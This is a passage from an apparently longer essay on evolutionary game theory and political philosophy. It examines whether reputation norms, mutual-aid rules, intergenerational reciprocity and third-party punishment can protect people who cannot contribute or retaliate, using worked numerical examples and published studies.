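All this assumes that some observers adopt the excuse, and nothing in the models gives them a particular reason to. In the leading-eight framework, the assessment norm is fixed for the whole population, and players choose only how to act under it. If the norm includes the excuse, no able person gains by refusing Carol. Without it, an able person gains by helping her only when they need to repair a bad reputation under L1 or L2. Both norms are equilibria, and able people as a group are slightly better off without the excuse. Reputation can enforce a duty to the powerless as firmly as any other duty, but whether a community has such a duty must depend on something else, perhaps sympathy, religion or historical accident.

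### Judging the person who was refused

Disagreement also affects able people. In a large group, neighbours form different opinions of Dave, and then of Bob for refusing Dave, until cooperation becomes hard to sustain. Kobe University describes a remedy that Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues proposed in *PNAS* in 2026. In their model, observers use each act to update their opinion of the recipient as well as the helper. If Alice sees Bob help Charlie, she infers that Charlie is worth helping, or at least that Bob thinks so.

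Recipient image scoring worked especially well. Under this rule, observers rate a person as good after seeing that person receive help, and as bad after seeing someone refuse to help that person. Observers' opinions then converge without gossip or a public register. Tham's team tested over a million combinations of norms on a supercomputer and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative. All 61 included some updating of the recipient's reputation.

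These norms look dangerous for someone whom others habitually refuse. In the simple case where everyone sees everything, recipients keep the labels they have. Those with a good label get help, while those with a bad label are refused, and each refusal becomes evidence for the next.

The change matters most for people who aren't expected to help others. If observers judge only helpers, an infant keeps its good label however badly people treat it, and so does Carol once observers excuse her. Under recipient image scoring, either of them gets a bad label if a single neighbour forgets to help them, and the next neighbour then has grounds to refuse. Carol's excuse doesn't prevent this, because it covers only her own failures to help.

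The same mechanism can also help her. If Bob mends her roof in public, people who thought badly of her may reconsider, and another neighbour may bring firewood. But Bob has to act while her label is still bad, when the stricter norms would penalise him for helping. If he is respected enough to absorb that penalty, his public support could help her more than several days' work on the roof.

Tham warns that the tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, but says nobody yet knows whether people form reputations in this way. There is some evidence that they don't always. Glaubitz and Fu mention the "virtuous victims" effect, in which people think better of someone who has suffered a crime. This effect is closer to their forgiving norms than to recipient image scoring, and it would help Carol if people saw neglect as a wrong done to her. They also note that manipulative people exploit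 it.

### Labels for whole groups

Observers often know little about a person beyond their group. In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann argue that people tend to start with an intuitive mistrust of outsiders, which leads them to favour their own group. When this mistrust becomes part of the assessment norm, an individual's excuse makes no difference to the judgement.

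Martinez-Vaquero modelled the extreme case. Intolerant people label everyone in the other group bad, whatever they have done, and refuse to help them. They also label anyone who helps a member of that group bad and anyone who refuses good. If Carol belongs to the other group, Bob's neighbours will punish him for mending her roof and respect him for refusing. This is close to the situation Hume described in the Americas, where only the good opinion of other Europeans mattered to a European.

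Poverty makes it worse, because observers in this model count failing to help for lack of means as a refusal. In one of Martinez-Vaquero's examples, an intolerant rich group makes up 70% of the population and a tolerant poor group 30%. By the model's formulas, inequality is so great that the rich always have the resources to help and the poor never do, which puts the whole poor group in Carol's position.

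Under L3 to L6, members of this minority are about three times as willing to help the rich people who shun them as to help one another. They apply the same norm as everyone else, see that their own people never help, and conclude that most of them are bad. Under L1 and L2 they are willing to help everybody, because each of them regards themselves as bad and a bad agent is supposed to help anyone under these norms. They have nothing to give in either case, but the attitude they hold under L3 to L6 would do real damage in a minority that was poor but still able to help.

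Inequality also helps intolerance to spread. Tolerant populations that could resist it when resources were equal often cannot when resources are unequal. Once one group has become intolerant, the other almost always follows, and no change in economic conditions makes a fully intolerant population tolerant again. Redistribution can prevent this if it makes people more equal and comes early enough. L7 and L8 resist intolerance under all conditions, partly because tolerant people who follow them refuse the intolerant more often. But Carol gets no help under these two norms, because the same strictness excludes anyone who cannot earn a good label.

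Group labels can arise without hostility. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models observers who watch one randomly chosen member of a group and give everyone in the group the same label, which saves them the effort of looking up each individual's record. When members of each group share their opinions only with one another, people help their own group more because they agree with its members more often about who is good, even though no one in the model prefers their own group. The effect is strongest under Stern Judging.

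Stereotyping can raise cooperation if stereotypes are more widely shared than individual reputations, because it reduces disagreement. But it also weakens the reason to behave well, since one person's conduct hardly affects a large group's label. In simulations by Kawakatsu and colleagues, with public information and help worth three times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, defectors could take over once discriminators relied on stereotypes about two thirds of the time. When looking people up became easier, a population could keep stereotyping long after individual records would have served it better, then stop all at once.

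A group label may be the best one available to Carol, depending on the group. Suppose observers judge her by whichever member of her household of five they happen to watch, and the other four help whenever they should. Observers will watch one of those four 80% of the time, so her label is good about 81% of the time, compared with 5% if they judged her alone. Her relatives share the label, so theirs is bad 19% of the time. Each also has less reason to help, since a refusal affects the household's label only one time in five. A selfish relative who ignores the others' losses gains from helping only if the benefit is more than five times what the helper gives up. If observers instead group Carol with other people who cannot help, whichever member they watch will fail to help, and her label will again be good only 5% of the time.

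## Mutual-aid rules that include members who cannot contribute

Sugden devised his rule of standing for the Mutual Aid Game, his model of a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. Workers took up a voluntary collection whenever illness or injury kept one of them from work. Sugden later discussed a version of the game in which some members, like Carol, can draw on the collection but never pay into it. This version shows that selfish people can have good reason to support her once everyone expects it. Philosophers disagree about whether selfish people would ever adopt such a rule, and whether they would keep it after noticing a cheaper one.

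### The Mutual Aid Game

In each period, one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and every other worker decides whether to contribute. The recipient gains much more from a contribution than the giver loses. After each period, the group has a fixed chance of continuing for another.

Standing works much as it does in the donation game. If the sick worker is in good standing, all the others must contribute; otherwise nobody does. A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses his good standing until he makes the next required contribution.

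In the amended version, a few members fall sick as often as everyone else but can never contribute. The only change to the rule is that these members always keep their good standing. Sugden notes that the amended rule is still an equilibrium if there are not too many such members.

In a hypothetical group of ten, only Carol is unable to contribute. Each member is sick one period in ten, and each contribution takes 1 from the giver and gives the sick member 3. When Bob is sick, he receives 24 from the eight other able members, an average of 2.4 per period. He contributes 1 in each of the nine periods in ten when he is well, an average of 0.9, so his average gain is 1.5. If the group never collected for Carol, he would contribute in one fewer period out of ten and average 1.6. With no scheme, he would average 0. Carol averages 2.7 if the group includes her and nothing if it doesn't.

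Now suppose Carol is sick and Bob thinks about keeping his money. Refusing saves him 1. Let *p* be the chance of another period, and *L* his expected loss from being in bad standing. If there is another period, he has a one in ten chance of being the sick worker, in which case he misses out on 24. He also stays in bad standing, because a sick worker has no chance to contribute, so he faces the same expected loss again. If he is well, he makes the next required contribution, which he would have made anyway, and his standing returns. So

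*L* = *p* × 0.1 × (24 + *L*), which gives *L* = 2.4*p*/(1 − 0.1*p*).

The loss is greater than the 1 he saves when 2.5*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.4. Refusing for good would save him 1 now but lose him 1.5 in every later period, so it also leaves him worse off when *p* is above 0.4. Even a group that expects to last only two periods on average meets this condition, since its chance of another period is 0.5.

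Carol has no part in this. If Bob neglects her, the other able workers later refuse to help him, whether or not the person he neglected could have hurt him.

The threshold for a single unable member understates how much Sugden's proviso about numbers matters. The table uses the same costs and benefits but varies how many of the ten members cannot contribute.

| Members who cannot contribute | Able member's average if the group includes them | Able member's average if it leaves them out | Chance of another period needed for inclusion |
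|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | No chance is enough |

When six members cannot contribute, the scheme takes exactly as much from the able members as it gives them, so they would lose nothing by destroying it.

The example also assumes that Carol needs help no more often than anyone else, which favors the argument. If she needs help in every period, every worker who is well must contribute 1 for her each time, on top of the collection for whoever else is sick. An able worker then averages 0.7, compared with 1.6 if the group leaves her out. A worker who refuses to contribute at all can save 2 in a single period, and the chance of another period must exceed about 0.77 to deter him. The rule can still be stable, but able workers give up more than half of what the scheme could have brought them.

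### Providers and recipients

Some philosophers understand justice as a system of rules that people follow for mutual advantage. The vulnerability objection is that such a system would give nothing to people who have nothing to offer, and so cannot be a proper account of justice. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replied that the objection rests on an extra assumption that only people who contribute have a claim to a share, which he called the Contribution Requirement. He argued that a theory of mutual advantage can do without this assumption, and offered a game as proof.

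*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes the version of this Provider-Recipient Game in Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2019). In each round, members are randomly paired and assigned roles. Members are active in some rounds and inactive in others, and only active members can be providers. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good for both of them. An inactive recipient has no choice and gets whatever the provider gives.

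Without rules, selfish providers would give inactive recipients nothing. Vanderschraaf prevents this with rules that label each member innocent or guilty. A member is innocent if they have always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if they have ever offered an innocent partner less. Providers must offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients must accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one.

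If Bob keeps everything when his partner is Carol, he suffers in both roles. As a recipient he gets no offers, and as a provider he has his product destroyed by active recipients. A recipient who punishes a guilty provider by turning down a generous offer loses a share of the good, whereas withholding help from an offender in the Mutual Aid Game saves money.

Carol is never a provider in this game, so she never makes an offer and can never become guilty. The rules therefore need no special exemption for her. Unlike image scores, Vanderschraaf's labels record only what people did when they had something to share.

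Everyone in the ordinary version of the game is inactive some of the time. Vanderschraaf shows that they all do better if providers always share equally than if providers keep everything or share only with active recipients. He also considered members whose luck is worse than average, including one whose partners are inactive every time he is a provider. This member has the most to gain from a rule of sharing only with active recipients, since he would never have to share. Even he does better under equal sharing with everyone, but only if he is inactive himself more than 29.29% of the time.

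Vanderschraaf thought his answer might extend justice too widely, because without a Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might also have to give the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. He concluded that the theory's real problem is the danger of including too many, rather than too few as critics had always claimed.

### A cheaper rule

Eriksson accepts the mathematics but thinks it concerns the wrong person. The 0.2929 threshold determines when someone who is sometimes inactive gains from equal sharing. Carol is always inactive, so she needs to know whether the others gain from sharing with her.

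The comparison behind the threshold also omits the option of sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive. It covers only sharing with everyone and sharing with nobody who is inactive. Able people have good reason to reject the second, because they would get no help when they had influenza. But excluding only the permanently inactive would give them the "same size of the pie, but fewer people to share with", in Eriksson's words. Bob averages 0 with no scheme, 1.5 with a scheme that includes Carol, and 1.6 with one that leaves her out, so he prefers to leave her out.

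Vanderschraaf can answer that under his rule nobody gains by refusing Carol, so the rule is stable. Eriksson replies that the stability comes entirely from the punishments. With suitable punishments, selfish people will keep to almost any pattern of behaviour, and Vanderschraaf gives them no reason to set up punishments that make each of them worse off. This seems right, because a rule that the ten workers collect for the foreman's horse whenever it goes lame would be just as stable. The calculation would be the same with the horse in Carol's place. The rule's stability is therefore weak evidence that people will actually look after Carol.

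Some philosophers have tried to show that people like Carol can contribute. They may be good at something else, as Stephen Hawking was at physics, or society could remove the obstacles that keep them from contributing. Eriksson agrees that these arguments cover many disabled people, but not all. Whether ramps and rehabilitation would benefit able people depends on what they cost and how much the new contributors produce.

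Other proposals count love or trust as a contribution. Eriksson points out that disabled people are as varied as anyone else, and some are not especially loving or trusting. She also thinks it would poison a relationship if one person's survival depended on making the other feel loved.

Another suggestion is that everyone can contribute at least by obeying the law. But selfish people will reward someone's obedience only if that person could do serious damage by disobeying, and the most vulnerable usually could not. Carol would therefore have a better claim if she were dangerous. Eriksson (2024) observes in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage", in Swedish) that a person's share would then depend on their capacity for extortion.

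Eriksson defines vulnerability by net contribution, so a person can be vulnerable in her sense while contributing something. Suppose Erik can contribute a little in the Mutual Aid Game. He is sick as often as each of the others, and each of them gives up 1 whenever he is sick. They gain from his membership only if his help is worth more than 1 to them, a third of what an ordinary contribution is worth. If he is sick twice as often as they are, it has to be worth more than 2. Such differences need not break up a scheme. In a doctoral thesis on indirect reciprocity, Marietta Leina found that cooperation can be an equilibrium under certain parameters even when helping is a greater burden for some people than for others. But this result leaves open what happens to someone who cannot help at all.

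### Whether anyone would adopt the rule

Vanderschraaf's game shows that protection can be stable under its assumptions. It doesn't show that protection would arise, because a rule can be stable without anybody having a reason to introduce it. It also doesn't show that protection would survive if the able could change the rule together, because people may introduce a rule for one reason and later agree to drop it for another.

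Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, sorts critics' objections similarly. Some critics say that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, a claim refuted by a single working example, which Vanderschraaf supplied. Others object that nothing guarantees protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and thinks defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. Critics are unlikely to agree, because many of them hold that justice requires the same basic concern for everybody in all relevant situations, and one favourable example doesn't show that mutual advantage meets this requirement.

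The most important objection for Carol is that protection is improbable. Van Schoelandt treats this as a subject for research into what makes inclusion more or less likely and what conditions leave people unable to cooperate. He notes that a modern economy may contain many people who can produce only a small surplus alongside others who produce a vast one. The number of people whom the more productive would rather exclude can therefore grow even if no one falls ill.

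Sugden has the most developed account of how a group might come to include a member who cannot contribute. He agrees with Eriksson that the relationship between able and unable members is not mutually advantageous. He suggests that practices of mutual aid begin as tacit agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest, and then spread. No such agreement would arise between a farmer who can help and one who can't.

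Once the practice exists, however, he thinks ordinary psychology could extend it. Hume observed that people tend to apply a general rule beyond the cases that gave rise to it, and the step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can" is small. The members may also feel that it would be inhumane to deny vital insurance to people who don't qualify through no fault of their own. They would then include Carol out of humanity at first, and self-interest would keep everyone to the rule afterwards.

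Sugden adds that people would come to see the rule as a moral obligation. When somebody deliberately frustrates an expectation that experience has justified, the victim feels resentment, and bystanders who follow the rule sympathise. His argument requires each member who follows the rule to prefer that every other member follows it too.

This condition is less likely to hold for Carol than for the others. If Bob might refuse anyone, Alice has reason to mind, since she could be next. But if he contributes for everyone except Carol, Alice loses nothing, and she saves 1 if Bob falls sick before he regains his standing. Only Carol has a grievance, and whether the others share it depends on how much they sympathise with her. Sugden's mechanism can still work, but it relies more on sympathy than it does when Bob refuses someone who can contribute.

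Sugden's account is a conjecture about psychology, and he gives no example of a workers' club that took this step. His closest example is the law of Hume's day, which required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children at the expense of local property owners. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this as a codified duty of the better-off to the desperately poor. The law did help people who could not pay anything back, but through a compulsory tax.

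The economist Ken Binmore is less hopeful about where sympathy leads. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (2001), he argues that the fuss about tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, has obscured the real problem with repeated games, which is how a society settles on one equilibrium. Several game theorists had already discovered the folk theorem in the early 1950s, which shows that a repeated game between patient players has a great many equilibria, many of them cooperative. Binmore thinks that our sense of fairness evolved as a way of choosing among them.

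Binmore traces fairness to the sharing of food, which works as insurance against hunger. A hunter who has plenty today feeds one who has nothing because their positions may be reversed tomorrow, but Carol's position will not be reversed. Binmore suspects that sharing began within families, where people valued relatives according to how closely they were related, and that groups later took in strangers by treating them as kin. How much a stranger counts is then a matter of convention, so a community could decide to count Carol as a sister.

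*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) describes fairness as a way of balancing power, not a substitute for it. Binmore expects mutual-aid conventions to change until they reflect what people could obtain by bargaining. Members who cannot contribute have nothing to bargain with, so if he is right, the weight that others give to their welfare should shrink over time unless some other motive maintains it.

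Binmore's account of foraging societies gives some support to this. Anthropologists widely agree that these societies shared food, especially meat, very equally and had no bosses. Binmore adds that infanticide and murder were common, and that members shared mostly because others would punish them if they did not. Equality among people who could hunt and punish evidently did not guarantee the safety of those who could do neither. But he gives no figures or reasons for the killings, so we cannot tell from his account how such groups usually treated their disabled members.

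### Changing the rule together

Suppose the ten workers have adopted the rule that includes Carol. No able worker gains by abandoning it alone, but if all nine abandon it together and keep the rest of the scheme, each gains 0.1 per period.

The equilibrium protects Carol against single members who defect, but the able members could still agree to replace the whole rule. If a change needs everyone's consent, she can block it, and she would, because her average would fall from 2.7 to 0. If a majority decides, or if the able members can meet without her, she cannot stop them.

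If people didn't know which member they would be, they would choose to include Carol. The average over all ten members is 1.62 if the group includes her and 1.44 if it doesn't, because every contribution is worth three times what the contributor gives up. This is the idea behind John Rawls's original position, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own place in it. Binmore accepts it as a description of how we judge fairness, but he denies that the imaginary agreement binds anyone. The nine able workers know that they are not Carol, so at any meeting they will compare the 1.5 they each get if she is included with the 1.6 they each get if she is not.

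The able workers can exclude Carol only if they know who is permanently unable, which may protect her to some degree. If they could not tell her from a worker with a long illness, they would have to cover both or neither. They might also misjudge one another. A selfish worker would vote for inclusion if he thought there was more than about a 6% chance that the others would wrongly class him as permanently unable, because he would then lose everything, while exclusion would save him only 0.1. And if investigating claims and keeping records cost more than 0.9 per period, exclusion would cost more than it saved.

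Eriksson finds both of these reasons weak in her Swedish paper. Severe disability is often easy to see, and exclusion is not always expensive, since many welfare policies are specifically for people who cannot work and a government can save money by abolishing them. In her earlier paper, she argues that ignorance mattered more in the distant past. Early humans may have found it too much trouble to distinguish the permanently disabled from the temporarily ill, and so evolved a general inclination to share with both. That would explain why many people now feel that they should help Carol, but it gives a selfish person with access to her medical records no reason to help her.

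Able members who care about Carol can make it worthwhile for the others to keep her. Suppose that Bob is her brother and will leave the scheme if the others drop her. Each of the other eight would save 0.1 by dropping Carol. They would also each lose Bob's contributions, worth 0.3, and save the 0.1 they spend on him. That would leave them with 1.4 each, less than the 1.5 they have now, so they do better to keep both. One such ally is enough in a group of any size, provided a contribution is worth more than twice what the contributor gives up.

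Eriksson doubts that love can protect the vulnerable in this way, because the relative who loves Carol will struggle to persuade people who get nothing from that affection. The threat to leave gives those people their own reason to protect her. But Bob would lose 1.6 per period by leaving, so the others may not believe he would do it. The threat also doesn't resolve Eriksson's other worries, that parents die and that some disabled people have nobody. She adds that members of a small cooperative can start again elsewhere, whereas a state includes all its citizens, and few of them can credibly threaten to go. A state's able citizens can't easily leave Carol behind either, but they can tie benefits to contributions, which would leave her with very little.

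A state can also require contributions instead of leaving them to individual choice. In *Relational equality, mutual benefit and social insurance*, Sugden (2022) defends social insurance with compulsory contributions and an unconditional guarantee of the opportunity to reach a minimum standard of living. His argument mainly concerns the bad luck that a market economy inevitably produces, but an unconditional guarantee would cover Carol too. The tax office would collect Bob's contribution whatever his neighbours thought of him. The threat to Carol would then come from voters, who can reduce the guarantee all at once.

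Here it may matter whether people think they owe Carol justice or humanity. Sugden asks what difference the label could make, given that everyone follows the rule and feels bound by it. Eriksson answers that accusing a government of injustice damages it more than accusing it of meanness, because justice is tied to the equal status of citizens. She adds that charity has rarely been enough to give all vulnerable people a decent life. Sugden seems right while the rule is in force, since Bob loses the same 24 whatever the others call his offence. But when the able members are considering a new rule, a widespread belief that dropping Carol would be unjust could stop them from doing it. That belief is a moral motive, though, and purely selfish voters would not have it.

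### Parents who can no longer work

Very old people are often powerless in the strict sense, because they cannot work or retaliate and will not recover. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1975 that selfish children could still support them. In Binmore's version of the argument, which uses mothers and daughters, each woman bakes two loaves when she is young and none when she is old, and would rather have one loaf at each age than two followed by none. The rule is that a daughter gives her mother a loaf if the mother followed the rule when she was young.

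A daughter who breaks the rule by eating both her loaves goes hungry later, because her own daughter will owe her nothing. She therefore feeds her mother, even though her mother has no power over her. If her mother broke the rule, the daughter keeps both loaves and remains in good standing, so she gains by punishing her.

This is indirect reciprocity over a lifetime, and it works only if each daughter knows how her mother treated her grandmother. There must also be no generation that everyone knows will be the last. Its members would keep both loaves because they would have no daughters to judge them, and their mothers, foreseeing this, would do the same. A joint change of rule is a danger here too. Each generation would like to give its own mothers nothing and persuade its daughters to start the practice afresh, and the arrangement lasts only if daughters refuse.

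This rule benefits everyone who follows it, unlike the rule that includes Carol in the workers' scheme. Each woman gives up a loaf when she has two and gets one back when she has none. The rule can even cover a woman disabled by an accident in middle age, provided she had already supported her mother.

The rule about feeding mothers does not cover a woman who was never able to bake. She gave her mother nothing, so the rule treats her like a woman who refused. It could be amended to excuse her, but an able woman gives up a loaf in exchange for one later, and a woman who never has a loaf cannot make that exchange. She is also unlikely to have a daughter. Her parents, and later her brothers and sisters, are usually the people who could feed her, and she will never decide whether they are fed in their old age. A community could decide that a man who neglects his disabled sister forfeits his own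 children's support, and he would feed her if his children went along with it. But the rule about the lame horse is stable for the same reason, and the community would need some motive other than its members' own advantage to adopt either rule.

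## Punishment by observers who were not harmed

Refusing to help offenders hurts them only if they need help. Suppose a landowner with his own carts, firewood and servants wants to take over Carol's vegetable garden. His neighbours could refuse him every favour and he would lose little. To stop him, somebody must be able to leave him worse off than if everyone ignored him, for instance by breaking down his fences. Third-party punishment occurs when an observer who was not harmed by an offence gives up something of their own to impose such a penalty.

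Refusing a favour saves an observer the effort or expense of helping, whereas punishing takes time, effort and the power to hurt, and it may provoke revenge. For example, if Alice rents her cottage from the landowner and breaks his fence to punish him, he could evict her.

The threat deters a selfish offender when

(chance of punishment) × (penalty) > gain from mistreatment.

If the garden is worth 20 to the landowner and Alice can impose a penalty of 60 on him, he leaves it alone when he thinks the chance that she will punish him is more than one in three. With ten such neighbours, each can be much less likely to punish him. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, his expected penalty is 10 × 0.05 × 60 = 30, which is more than the garden is worth to him.

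Victims who can fight back deter attackers in the same way. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a passer-by who can try to take an owner's property, worth *v*. If the owner yields, the passer-by gains *v*, and if she fights, each loses *c* on average. The passer-by loses on average by trying to take the property once the chance of a fight exceeds *v*/(*c* + *v*). This is the condition above with a penalty of *c* + *v*, because a fight makes the passer-by miss out on *v* and lose *c*.

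Some passers-by in this model accept a small loss to find out how the owner reacted last time, then take from owners who yielded and spare those who fought. This makes fighting worthwhile for owners, and in many cases the population ends up respecting everyone's property without checking. An owner who could never fight would then be safe too, as long as nobody could tell her from the others. But anyone can see that Carol is bedridden, so someone else has to threaten to retaliate on her behalf.

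### A recipient who can do nothing

*Third Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) reports experiments on whether people will pay to punish someone who treats a stranger unfairly. In the first, 66 students in Zurich played once, anonymously, in groups of three. Player A, the "dictator", received 100 points, worth real money, and could give player B anything from 0 to 50 in steps of ten. B started with no points and could do nothing to the other two. Player C, the observer, had 50 points and could spend any of them to reduce A's income by 3 points for each point spent. C decided in advance how much to deduct for each amount A might give, and gained no money from deductions. The instructions never mentioned punishment.

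About 60% of the observers punished at each level of giving below half. When A gave nothing, observers spent an average of 14 points on punishment, including those who spent none, and this reduced A's payoff by 42 points. That left A with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 A would have had after an equal split. Dictators gave an average of 24.5 of their 100 points, only slightly more than the 20% that people typically give when nobody can punish them.

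In another experiment, with 92 participants, recipients could punish either their own dictator or one from another group. Dictators lost about 13.6 points for every 10 they withheld when the victim punished them, but only about 6.2 when an outsider did. They therefore earned the most by splitting equally when victims punished, and by giving just 10 points when outsiders did. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports that observers also punished less often than victims, and spent less on it, in a game about repaying trust. Someone who mistreats Carol faces only the weaker penalty, the one from observers.

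Observers also considered what the victim had done. In a game where two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, who would receive triple the amount, observers spent an average of 3.35 points to punish a player who kept the points but whose partner passed theirs. If both players kept their points, observers spent an average of 0.58 points on each. The lighter punishment is reasonable when both players are able to give. But if observers mistake Carol's inability to give for selfishness, a person who refuses her may face only about a sixth of the usual penalty.

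These experiments show that many people will pay to punish on behalf of someone who cannot repay them. But the victim, B, was powerless only during the game and was otherwise much like the observer, C. The roles were assigned at random, so C could easily have been the one with nothing. Most people find it harder to imagine being a foreigner or a pig, so the results may not extend to foreigners or animals.

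### Several observers, and other societies

Fehr and Fischbacher thought more than one observer would usually be present in real life. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, likewise note that dictators may have profited from selfishness only because each group had a single observer. Two observers who behaved like the average student would together take 84 points from a dictator who gave nothing, more than the 50 points the dictator gained by being selfish.

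They might not behave that way together, since each could leave the punishing to the other. Kamei, Sharma and Walker varied the number of observers in experiments in India and the United Kingdom. British observers tended to rely on one another to punish, while Indian observers punished more when others were present. In both countries, observers also punished fellow observers who had failed to punish an offender. Ten neighbours may therefore protect Carol much better than one in some places and only slightly better in others.

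Societies also differ in how willing people are to punish at all. Researchers have found some willingness in each of 15 very different societies, but Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa were much less willing to punish than students in Atlanta who played the same games. A review by Molho et al. (2024) concludes that the frequency and form of punishment differ substantially across societies. Carol's safety would therefore depend partly on where she lives, even if people everywhere disapproved of stealing her vegetables.

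### Outside the laboratory

An offender in these games usually cannot retaliate against the punisher. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, tested people who faced that risk. Actors dropped either a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish in front of passengers standing alone on railway platforms in Cologne. Other passengers judged the bag to be worse, but between 14% and 15% of the 404 passengers tested objected, whichever item was dropped.

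In half of the trials, the actor then dropped some books, so that passengers could also punish by withholding help. Only 12% to 13% helped to pick them up, compared with 43% in an earlier study where the actor had not littered. When passengers had this option, the share who objected to the littering also fell from 20% to 9%. Passengers evidently found it much easier to withhold help than to confront someone.

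Fear of retaliation may explain this. In a survey at the same stations, 54% of people who disliked the littering but would not object to it cited that fear when the offence was the cup, and 67% did when it was the bag. If the same is true of cruelty, the people who would treat Carol worst are also the ones her neighbours would be most afraid to challenge. But litter has no particular victim, and people may be braver when someone is in danger.

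In *When and why do third parties punish outside of the lab*, Pedersen, McAuliffe and colleagues asked people in the United States and Japan to recall the last time they had seen someone mistreat another person, and what they did about it. They also measured how much each participant valued the victim's welfare, by offering choices between money for the participant and $75 for the victim. In the analysis of 1,294 people, participants who put no value on the victim's welfare had an estimated 1% to 2% chance of having punished the offender.

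People more often intervened without punishing, for instance by separating the two parties or calling the police. In the study's regression, an American student who gave no weight to the victim's welfare had about a 28% chance of either intervening or punishing, compared with about 55% for one who valued it as much as their own. Pedersen and colleagues think laboratory games exaggerate punishment because the games prompt people to consider it and often offer no other way to respond. This seems plausible, although memories of old quarrels can be inaccurate and people may recall their own behavior too favorably.

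An intervention protects Carol at the time, but it may not deter the landowner from trying again. The people most likely to intervene are those who already care about her, so intervention offers little protection to someone nobody values.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people punish mainly to protect those their own welfare depends on, such as relatives, friends and allies. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* similarly proposes that punishing on another's behalf comes from a psychology for defending one's own interests. People who see someone mistreated may reasonably fear they will be next. On that account, Alice should mind a theft from Bob more than a theft from Carol, who is bedridden, because a man who robs Carol may still be afraid to rob Alice.

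### Who pays for the punishing

Suppose ten neighbours all want to keep the landowner out of Carol's garden, and whoever punishes him loses 5 units. Each would rather someone else did it. Henrich and Boyd use the term "second-order free riders" for people who cooperate in the main activity but shirk punishing. Such people get the same protection as the punishers without losing the 5 units.

If nobody ever offended, punishers would never bear the burden of punishing, so they would do as well as non-punishers. But Panchanathan and Boyd explain in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* that occasional offences by mistake are enough to put punishers at a disadvantage. Punishers then become rarer, until deliberate offenders have little to fear.

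Panchanathan and Boyd proposed a solution in 2004. In their model, members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, then play a long game of mutual aid. "Shunners" contribute to the project and punish anyone who did not by refusing them aid. As under Sugden's rule of standing, this refusal doesn't damage the shunners' reputation, and they keep what they would have given. People who contribute but help everybody do slightly worse than shunners because they give more aid.

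Contributing is worthwhile as long as a member gives up less than they expect to gain from mutual aid. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, a group of 100 stays together for 20 periods on average, each act of help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 2, and helpers fail by mistake 5% of the time. By their formula, mutual aid is then worth about 18 units to each member, so the group can demand a contribution of up to that amount.

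The formula includes neither the project's benefit nor who receives it. A group could therefore choose Carol's care as its project, as in Sugden's amended mutual-aid scheme. She wouldn't have to belong to the group, because the threat of exclusion applies to the people who are supposed to help her.

It is much harder to see how such a rule would begin. Suppose a few villagers start refusing aid to anyone who neglects Carol, in a village where neglecting her has never affected who receives aid. Their neighbours see them refusing to help members in good standing, and so stop helping them. The more valuable mutual aid is, the more these few villagers lose. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance, deliberate calculation or competition between groups could overcome this barrier, because groups with useful projects do better. But Carol's gain raises the group's average only if she is a member.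 If she is an outsider, those processes would work against a rule that helps her.

A 2005 comment in *Nature*, *Human cooperation*, objected that the model leaves out second-order free riders, so the problem remains unsolved. A simpler difficulty is that punishment in Panchanathan and Boyd's model is profitable because it consists of refusing help. The landowner doesn't need help, so the villagers would still have to find somebody willing to break his fences.

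### Punishing to look trustworthy

Punishers might also make up for what they lose by punishing if the act impresses other people. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models people choosing partners whose honesty they cannot see directly. Suppose half of the villagers are trustworthy, and Bob would gain 10 from a trustworthy business partner but lose 20 to a dishonest one. He would turn down a villager he knew nothing about, because he would lose 5 on average. If trustworthy people are four times as likely as dishonest ones to punish the landowner, 80% of punishers are trustworthy, and Bob would gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average by choosing one. In this example, choosing a punisher is worthwhile for Bob whenever trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as dishonest ones to punish.

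Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy people are more likely to punish because they lose less by it on balance. They have more partners, who may protect them against revenge, and they gain more from preventing harm, because leaders may reward them or the victim may return the favour. Carol can't return it, so punishing on her behalf may be a weaker signal of trustworthiness. If trustworthy people were only one and a half times as likely as others to punish on her behalf, 60% of punishers would be trustworthy and Bob would lose 2 on average by choosing a punisher. The other advantages don't depend on Carol, so the signal could survive in a village where leaders reward people who defend the weak.

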